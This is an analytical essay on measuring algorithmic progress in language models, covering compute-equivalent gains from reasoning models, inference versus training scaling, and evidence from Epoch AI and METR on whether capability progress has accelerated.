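The known sources of progress since GPT-2 add up to much less than the highest estimates. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, and he doubts that their algorithms differ by nearly enough to explain it. At the rate Patel and Han measured, the gain over six years would be about 15-fold. Synthetic data, post-training and larger gains at frontier scale could explain part of the difference, since Patel and Han's experiment covers none of these, but the tenfold estimate may also be too high.

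## How large is the gain from reasoning models on the same measure?

Neither the eight-month estimate nor Patel and Han's experiment covers post-training, so the gain from reasoning models needs a separate estimate. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI found that the first reasoning models did about as well on science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models would have with ten times the training compute. That is close to the 9.6-fold gain the 2024 study gives for the transformer. Epoch AI introduces the essay by claiming that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, "at least on some benchmarks". But the two figures measure different things, and much of the reasoning models' gain depends on inference compute, which a compute-equivalent gain leaves out.

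### From a benchmark score to training compute

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Its likely predecessor was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length. Ho and Berg compare such pairs in four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores and training compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that predicts score from pre-training compute.
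2. Choose a reasoning model and its closest non-reasoning counterpart.
3. Read off the curve how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that by the compute used to train the counterpart.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, Ho and Berg compare GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 at a high reasoning setting. The curve implies that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1-high. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models they study used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, so adjusting for the difference would lower the gain to no less than about 7.5 times.

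The shape of the curve matters more. In an invented example, an ordinary model scores 50%, and its score would rise with compute as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log₁₀ m))

Here m is the multiple of its original compute, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Ten times the compute raises the score to 77% if k is 1.2, or to 71% if k is 0.9.

| Reasoning model's score | Gain with the steeper curve (k = 1.2) | Gain with the flatter curve (k = 0.9) |
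|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| 76% | 9.1 | 19 |
| 90% | 68 | 280 |
| 95% | 280 | 1,900 |

The gain at 76% differs by a factor of two depending on the curve used. Moving from 90% to 95%, near the top of the scale, at least quadruples the gain.

Ho and Berg note that their own curves have this kind of bias. Later models in a family have better algorithms as well as more compute, so their scores rise faster than compute alone would explain. This makes the fitted curve too steep and the estimated gain too low. They also warn that a very large gain may correspond to a training run nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude bigger than today's largest.

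### A range from 1 to 100

Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other OpenAI models. They then tried Anthropic's Claude models. The gains ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

The pairings are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Ho and Berg assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, the estimate counts those improvements as gains from reasoning. Several other families had too few models for a usable curve. DeepSeek's pair is complicated because DeepSeek trained its ordinary model, V3, partly on the outputs of an early version of its reasoning model, R1.

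The gain also varies by task. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection for which they had scores from both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement (a compute-equivalent gain of about 1), while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models were little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

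Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training works best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics. Benchmarks contain unusually many such tasks. The central estimate comes from only three benchmarks, all in science or mathematics, so it probably overstates the gain across everything people use language models for. The bias in the curve lowers the estimate, and Ho and Berg can't say which effect is larger.

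### Better training or longer thinking?

Ho and Berg divide the gain using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". They treat the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as the effect of reasoning training, and the further improvement with extended thinking as the effect of longer thinking. The two contributions are roughly equal. Since gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

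Differences in output length blur this division. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20, so the total increase is roughly 20- to 60-fold. Larger thinking budgets also tend to produce larger gains, so a reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain depends on how much inference compute it uses.

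Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at the University of Oxford, interprets the same data differently in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plots scores against the number of output tokens, draws a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, and measures how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls below it. He attributes this gap between the models at equal output length to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer outputs.

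| Benchmark | Training, at equal output length | Longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The Mock AIME result depends partly on using a straight line for scores that must fall between 0% and 100%. Ord says an S-shaped curve would be more accurate, but that longer outputs would still account for most of the improvement.

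Ord is right to adjust for the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes with extended thinking off. However, his method credits longer outputs alone for improvements that may require both training and length. In the comments on his later post *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a reader asks whether the purely pre-trained version of Grok 4 could match the finished model just by running 100 times longer. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning is what lets a model make good use of longer chains of thought, but his main point is that someone still has to pay for those chains every time the model answers.

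There is also some experimental evidence that training improves the reasoning itself. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved the moves that very small models proposed in game puzzles and their choices among those moves, though the models still struggled with puzzles that took more than five moves to solve.

Under Shapley values, which the image and language studies use to divide credit, training's share of the gain depends heavily on the answer to the commenter's question. On MATH level 5, training alone adds 6 points, while training and longer outputs together add 34. If the older model would gain nothing from 30 times as many tokens, training's share is the average of 6 and 34, or 20 points (59% of the total). If it would gain the full 28 points, training's share is only 6 points (18%), which corresponds to Ord's division.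 An even split is also possible, and these data aren't enough to determine which split is right.

Converting the gain into training compute is a problem under both readings. A later paper by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, cites two earlier estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute. At that rate, 30 times the inference compute is worth about 9.7 times the training compute (30^(2/3)), which is nearly the whole tenfold gain.

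Reasoning models may therefore largely substitute inference compute for training compute. The exchange rate between the two is known only roughly, and one of the two estimates comes from board games. Reasoning training was still a real advance, because a model needs some method for using extra inference compute. But a tenfold gain of this kind is less valuable than a tenfold reduction in training compute that doesn't increase inference compute.

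### Is the gain as large as the transformer's?

Ho and Berg write that, on the benchmarks they used, reasoning models plausibly brought a larger gain than the transformer. Whether the gain is larger depends on which estimate of the transformer's gain is used. A tenfold gain is about equal to the 2024 study's estimate, but far below the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2023 training budgets.

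Whether transformers or reasoning models look like the larger advance may depend on the measure. Both transformer estimates use next-token loss, which barely reflects the effects of post-training, so reasoning models might show no gain at all on it. On a benchmark like GPQA Diamond, the transformer's gain might look enormous, because an LSTM would probably do little better than guess at any affordable training budget. The compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer could then be impossible to estimate.

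The scales also differ. The transformer's measured gain grows with training compute, while Ho and Berg have only a few reasoning models from a narrow range of sizes. Inference compute differs even more. An LSTM and a transformer compared on loss predict the same tokens, but a reasoning model may write dozens of times as many tokens as its counterpart to answer the same question.

For a fair comparison, researchers would need to train LSTMs and transformers at several compute budgets, make an ordinary and a reasoning version of each model, and test them all on tasks chosen in advance. They would count all training compute, including reinforcement learning, and give every model the same inference compute per question. Few developers have reason to train large LSTMs now, but comparing ordinary and reasoning versions of transformers is feasible.

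In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this. They had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other. At equal size, the reasoning models did better in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters scored 55.4, while an ordinary model with 14 billion scored 53.6.

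At equal compute, the ordinary models usually did better, because the reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long. On general multiple-choice questions, for example, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model used a fifth as much training compute as a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model and reached about the same accuracy. Reasoning models were competitive mainly on open-ended tasks, especially at 7 billion parameters or more.

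These compute figures evidently cover only fine-tuning, since the larger model would have taken more compute to pre-train. Including pre-training would make reasoning look better, because fine-tuning uses much less compute than pre-training. It would not change the comparison at equal inference compute. There, the ordinary models were clearly ahead on multiple-choice questions, and the gap was much smaller on open-ended ones. Boizard and colleagues also trained their models to imitate reasoning, without reinforcement learning, so their results may not apply to frontier models.

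### How it compares with other post-training methods

A tenfold gain is not unusual for a post-training method. Davidson and colleagues calculated gains for methods that researchers had published by 2023, and Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI summarises them as usually 5- to 30-fold each. Some examples are:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 on many benchmarks | about 10 times |
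| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | no increase |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model choose one | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 200 times |
| An agent that searches over possible actions | more than 10 on a programming benchmark | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | no increase |
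| Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, using human feedback | more than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | no increase |

Many of these estimates are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often had published scores for only one larger model to compare with. For chain-of-thought prompting, they found that on some mathematics benchmarks the prompts improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both on the same number of tokens, so the larger one used about nine times as much training compute. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the exercise with newer models.

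Chain-of-thought prompting is the closest precedent for reasoning models. It produced a similar gain and similarly relies on extra inference compute. Some of its benefit was already in the baseline, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out a chain of thought before Anthropic introduced extended thinking. The tenfold gain from reasoning models therefore probably adds to part of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

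The breadth of the gain from reasoning training is a better reason to treat reasoning models as a major advance than its size. Reasoning models improved on about nine in ten of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, whereas many of the older methods improved performance on only a few kinds of task.

### Later models and larger reinforcement-learning runs

Ho and Berg's estimate is for reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. It is still the only one for reasoning models among the published estimates listed in Ho's 2026 essay. Ho writes that developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend. The list also includes an Anthropic estimate that post-training efficiency improves threefold a year, but Anthropic calls this estimate informal and doesn't explain it.

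Scores for newer models give indirect evidence. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. The reasoning version scores 144.8 on Epoch AI's capability index, and the other scores 139.0. The best non-reasoning models have gained about 6 points a year, so the difference equals roughly a year of their progress. That progress came from more compute as well as better algorithms, so the index alone doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain.

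Turning on the reasoning mode of a newer model can make much less difference. *ActuBench* (2026), a benchmark of actuarial questions, compares six models with their reasoning modes on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average and made inference about 2.5 times as expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 85% to 98%, but the other five models gained under 2 points on average, and one did slightly worse. In *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini*, Mühlbacher (2026) similarly found that only Claude models improved consistently with more thinking on a benchmark of research tasks. These tests probably understate the total gain from reasoning, because a model usually keeps the benefits of reasoning training when its reasoning mode is off.

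In a later paper, Ord examines what happens as developers scale up reinforcement learning. He uses charts OpenAI published with o1 that show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching the effect of 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. As a check, he notes that o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and could match o1's scores with about a third as many tokens.

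At the same exchange rate as before, a threefold saving in inference compute is equivalent to about doubling the training compute. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would then give a compute-equivalent gain of only about 2. For o3, this was still large relative to the compute added, because in Ord's illustration the extra reinforcement learning raised total training compute by only about 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute.

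According to Ord, a chart from xAI suggests that by July 2025, Grok 4's training used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute by 5.5, for the same twofold benefit. On these rough figures, using the extra compute for more pre-training would work better, provided there was enough data.

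Longer responses may help explain the poor returns. In the discussion under *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1's responses grew steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If response length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure. Ord estimated it from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and developers had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training budget. In one study at much smaller scale, a better method more than doubled the improvement from each increase in compute.

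Newer models also need fewer tokens to reach a given score. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, although the cost fell only about threefold because its tokens were more expensive. If this continues, reasoning models will depend less on extra inference compute, and more of their advantage will come from greater efficiency. But GPT-5.2 also has other improvements, so we can't attribute the whole saving to reasoning training.

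## Did progress change pace when reasoning models arrived?

AI models' scores on tests of general capability began rising faster in 2024, the year OpenAI released o1. The evidence for this is fairly good, although it comes mostly from mathematics and programming. There is much weaker evidence that the compute needed for a given capability also began falling faster. Only this second change would mean that the halving time had shortened.

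### Eight curves and four measures

The most direct test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April. It uses four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.
- METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Epoch AI uses the logarithm.
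- A mathematics index combines results from several mathematics benchmarks.
- A fourth index uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is capability, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
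| Reasoning split | A separate a and b for each type of model | A jump and a new rate for reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a single breakpoint | At most one change of rate, at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c × ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
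| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | A rate that grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves on their predictions. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured its error over the next six months, then added one observation and repeated. The reasoning split predicted best on the Capabilities Index, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The result was broadly the same when Epoch AI used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of every model that set a record.

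This is better evidence that progress sped up than that reasoning models caused it. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. Almost all the reasoning models are recent, so they would lie on a steeper line than earlier models if progress had accelerated smoothly. The split would then fit well even if reasoning made no difference. Epoch AI also points out that "reasoning" covers several changes made within a few months of each other. Developers scaled up inference compute, put more reinforcement learning into post-training, and trained models to write out their reasoning.

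The series are also short. The first fits used as few as four or five observations, and leaving out one model could sometimes change which curve ranked first. The split also benefits from hindsight. For the Capabilities Index, testing starts in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so nobody could yet have fitted a line to reasoning models. Epoch AI doesn't explain in its published method how it scored the split for those early dates.

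WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration, and a single line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Its first prediction test starts in January 2025, after o1's release, so none of the predictions had to span the arrival of reasoning models, and the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

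The three measures that showed faster progress consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, which suit reasoning training unusually well. Progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

### The size of the jump

In September 2026, Epoch AI refitted the two lines for the Capabilities Index, using 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning ones. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. That is similar to the 5.7-point gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B.

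The steeper slope soon added more points than the initial jump. Within a year it had added nearly 8, assuming non-reasoning models would have continued on their earlier trend. That assumption is hard to check because the last non-reasoning model in the trend is GPT-4.5, from February 2025, and Epoch AI treats every later model as a reasoning model.

### A break five months early

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimates the date of the break from the data. It fits two joined line segments to the 17 models that set records on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the rate rises from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the Bayes factor of 5.7 is moderate evidence for two segments over one line.

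OpenAI released o1-preview five months after that bend. The 90% interval for the bend's date, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before the release.

The method may partly explain the early break. The segments have to meet at the break, so the fit can't represent a jump. The September 2026 line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A fit with joined segments would therefore tend to place the break several months too early, even if nothing had changed until OpenAI released o1-preview.

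But non-reasoning models also improved faster from spring 2024. In Epoch AI's scores, the best non-reasoning score barely rose between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 (GPT-4) to 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus). It then rose from 127.6 in April 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. The 6-point average combines an almost flat year with a fast one. GPT-4 affects this average a lot because it lies three points above the fitted line, and its score is uncertain by several points. Even so, reasoning at length can't explain all of the speed-up.

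The break is also harder to interpret because the earlier rate of 8 points a year depends partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI warns are very uncertain. The analysis did not compare its two-segment fit with smooth exponential growth. Ho and colleagues also assumed a single breakpoint in their work on detecting accelerations, but they note that real accelerations may be more continuous.

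Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the index's scale. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. A rise from 140 to 150 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 120 to 130. Stretching or compressing the upper part of the scale would therefore create or remove an acceleration.

### METR's time horizons

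Time horizons have a more natural unit, the time humans take to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the peer-reviewed paper on the method, found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated the estimates with a larger set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
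|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(METR didn't retest models from before 2023, so the first row uses their older estimates in both columns.)

The rows overlap, and the start date strongly affects the trend. On the newer tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November version. A trend that begins in 2024 leaves out those flat months. The Capabilities Index is also nearly flat in 2023, so part of the acceleration in both measures may come from an unusually slow year after GPT-4.

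The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

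Epoch AI applied its two-segment method to the older horizons and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, a month after o1-preview. That date fits the arrival of reasoning models better than April does. But the breaks in the two measures are six months apart, so neither date is very reliable.

### Has the faster rate held?

Publicly released models have kept improving by about 15 points a year on the Capabilities Index, the same rate estimated from data up to December 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026.

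Time horizons can no longer show whether progress has changed pace. When METR last updated its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *METR time horizons*, an essay about the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR probably can't test that prediction until it has longer tasks.

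METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main figure, which is that on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, the company's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

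The baseline for this comparison starts just before the April 2024 break, so the report describes a second speed-up on top of the first. METR attributes about 80% of this second speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

The difference from the steady public trend comes largely from unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Globaia reports that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's figure of 1.7, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

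Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the decision, saying the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If growth was unusually slow, part of this second speed-up is a return to normal, and the same could be true of the first.

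### Why faster scores don't identify the cause

All these measures plot capability against time. A line can become steeper because developers increase training compute faster, spend more on data, let models use more inference compute, or find better algorithms. A halving time measures only progress that reduces the training compute needed for a given result.

The three Llama 3.1 models allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise training compute can explain. Meta trained them on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. The 405-billion-parameter model used about 51 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter model and scored 129.0 on the index, compared with 115.4. That is about 8 points for each tenfold increase in training compute.

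At that exchange rate, 8 points a year corresponds to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, and 15 points to a 75-fold increase. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year throughout, as in Epoch AI's trend for notable models, the yearly gain from other improvements has to rise from 2.4-fold to 18-fold. If that gain stays at 2.4-fold, training compute has to grow about 31-fold a year to reach 75-fold.

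Training compute didn't grow that fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 and about 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, only a threefold increase in 29 months. At 8 points per tenfold increase, the extra compute accounts for 4 of the 24 points between the two models. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the later speed-up at Anthropic.

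The other 20 points correspond to a gain of roughly 11-fold a year, but this figure isn't a clean measure of algorithmic progress. It depends heavily on the exchange rate, which falls as the Llama models get larger. The estimate is 5-fold a year using only the two smaller models and about 90-fold using only the two larger ones.

Epoch AI's index also includes the effect of inference compute. Its entries for GPT-5 and o3 use their "high" reasoning settings, and its entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows 64,000 tokens of thinking. GPT-4 had no reasoning mode. A one-time increase in thinking would raise the level of the index but not its slope. Inference compute could explain the steeper slope only if developers kept increasing it or kept finding ways for models to get more out of it.

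Spending on data has also grown. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. The halving time includes gains from better data, but if progress sped up because developers spent more on data, it may slow when spending stops growing, even if researchers keep having ideas at the same rate.

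How large METR's result looks also depends on how much of the progress came from compute. Suppose growth in training compute supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and has continued at the same rate. For total progress to be 1.9 times as fast, everything else must now contribute 2.8 times as much as before.

### Efficiency estimates on recent data

Several estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls use data from after 2023, and most are higher than the 2024 study's estimate of threefold per year. The table gives Epoch AI's updated interval for that study.

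| Estimate | Approach | Fall in required compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a yearly trend, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Effect of compute taken from Llama families | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Direct comparison of models with similar scores | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
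| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute used to reach each capability level | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Ho, 2026 | Personal judgement, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges in the last two rows are 80% intervals, while the range for direct comparison is the spread of the results. The 2-to-50 range for the Llama method is from Ho's 2026 list, and the paper's own range starts lower.

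The central figures rise from 3-fold to 10-fold a year or more, but they don't establish that progress sped up. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues used three methods and got estimates of 6, 10 and 20. Changing the method therefore moved the result more than threefold, while the 2024 study's estimate and the 2025 study's main estimate differ only by a factor of two. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3, even though they included some gains from post-training. A threefold yearly fall also lies inside every range in the table except the one for ordinary regression.

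The estimates also measure different things. The 2024 study tracks loss and leaves out post-training, while MIRI's estimate, by Aaron Scher, tracks benchmark scores and includes it. Scher fitted a separate line to the most compute-efficient models at each capability level. The compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year by the median of these lines, and nearly 60-fold by an average using weights he chose.

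Scher calls this "catch-up" progress, because it measures how quickly developers can repeat an existing result with less compute. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a developer that follows can train on a stronger model's output and already knows that the result is possible. Scher also scored reasoning models at their highest reasoning effort but counted only their training compute, so extra inference makes their training look more compute-efficient. Results for single capability levels can be extreme, and at one level required compute appears to fall 30,000-fold a year.

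His method gives one weak check on whether the rate changed. When he used only models from July 2024 onwards, the median was about 17-fold a year, almost the same as with his full dataset. But most of his data come from that period, so there is little earlier progress to compare it with.

The higher estimates are therefore not good evidence that progress sped up from its threefold rate, since differences in method and coverage alone could explain them. They aren't evidence of a constant rate either, because their ranges are wide enough that the rate could have doubled or tripled. Ho writes in a footnote to his essay that progress may have sped up in recent years, and that he is unsure how fast it was before post-training became more important.

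To test for a break in efficiency, researchers would need to apply one method to models from before and after September 2024, count post-training compute, and compare the models at equal inference compute, and none of these estimates does all three.

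## Does the transformer precedent justify counting reasoning models in the trend?

A forecaster who extends the eight-month halving time has to decide what to do about reasoning models, which arrived after the data end. One option is to add nothing, because the transformer was also a large advance and the trend absorbed it. In steps, the argument is:

1. The measured trend includes the transformer.
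2. A trend that includes past breakthroughs allows for future ones at the same average rate.
3. Reasoning training is an advance of the same kind as the transformer.
4. So reasoning models belong in the trend, and a forecaster who extends it needs no separate adjustment for them.

The claim about future breakthroughs is weak because the language-model record contains only one clear example. The comparison with the transformer holds for some purposes but fails on inference compute. Even if reasoning training is the same kind of advance, an adjustment may still be needed.

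### How much of the trend depends on one breakthrough?

Transformers are certainly in the data, but estimates of their contribution differ widely. Subtracting the transformer's estimated gain from the total shows how much is at stake:

| Account | Transformer's share of the total gain | Halving time with the transformer | Halving time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 23% | 7.5 months | 9.7 months |
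| Gundlach and colleagues | 72% | 11 months | about 41 months |

(The subtraction assumes that the whole gain went into the measured rate and that researchers would have found nothing else in its place.)

If the 2024 study is right, most progress came from sources other than the transformer, so the trend is a reasonable guide to ordinary progress and includes only a modest allowance for breakthroughs. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer accounts for much more of the trend, so extending the trend means predicting another advance of that size about once a decade.

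Forethought similarly says that its 13-month halving time for a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP would be far longer without the switch to transformers.

The transformer's gain keeps growing with compute, but only relative to an LSTM, so it can't sustain the trend for developers who already use transformers.

### What one event says about a rate

Suppose breakthroughs as large as the transformer arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, and exactly one arrived between 2012 and 2023. The 95% interval for λ, the expected number in eleven years, leaves out values that would make a single event very surprising:

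- At the lower limit, the chance of seeing at least one event is only 2.5%. Solving 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 0.03.
- At the upper limit, the chance of seeing no more than one event is only 2.5%. Solving e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 5.6.

| Expected number in eleven years | Average time between breakthroughs | Chance of at least one in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | about 430 years | 1% |
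| 1 | 11 years | 37% |
| 5.6 | 2 years | 92% |

One event is therefore very weak evidence of how often to expect the next. The calculation also favors the argument by assuming a constant rate, although the number of researchers and their budgets have grown greatly. The period begins just as AlexNet appeared, so the count is one or two depending on the exact starting date.

Counting reasoning models as a second event would help somewhat. Two events in the fourteen years from 2012 to 2026 give an interval from 0.24 to 7.2 events, or one breakthrough every 2 to 58 years. But using this count to support the argument would be circular, because part of what needs to be shown is that reasoning models are a breakthrough of the same kind.

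Defenders have a better reply, which is that the trend includes smaller gains as well as breakthroughs. Dario Amodei, quoted in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, says that AI companies often find efficiency gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about 2-fold, and very occasionally about 10-fold. If many small gains make up most of the total, the average could be fairly dependable even though large gains are rare.

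Amodei gives no frequencies, so the ones below are invented to show how well this reply works. They produce a halving time of about seven months. "Share of uncertainty" means each group's share of the variance in total progress (on a logarithmic scale) if gains arrive independently at random.

| Size of gain | Average number per decade | Share of progress | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
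| 1.2-fold | 30 | 46% | 11% |
| 2-fold | 6 | 35% | 31% |
| 10-fold | 1 | 19% | 58% |

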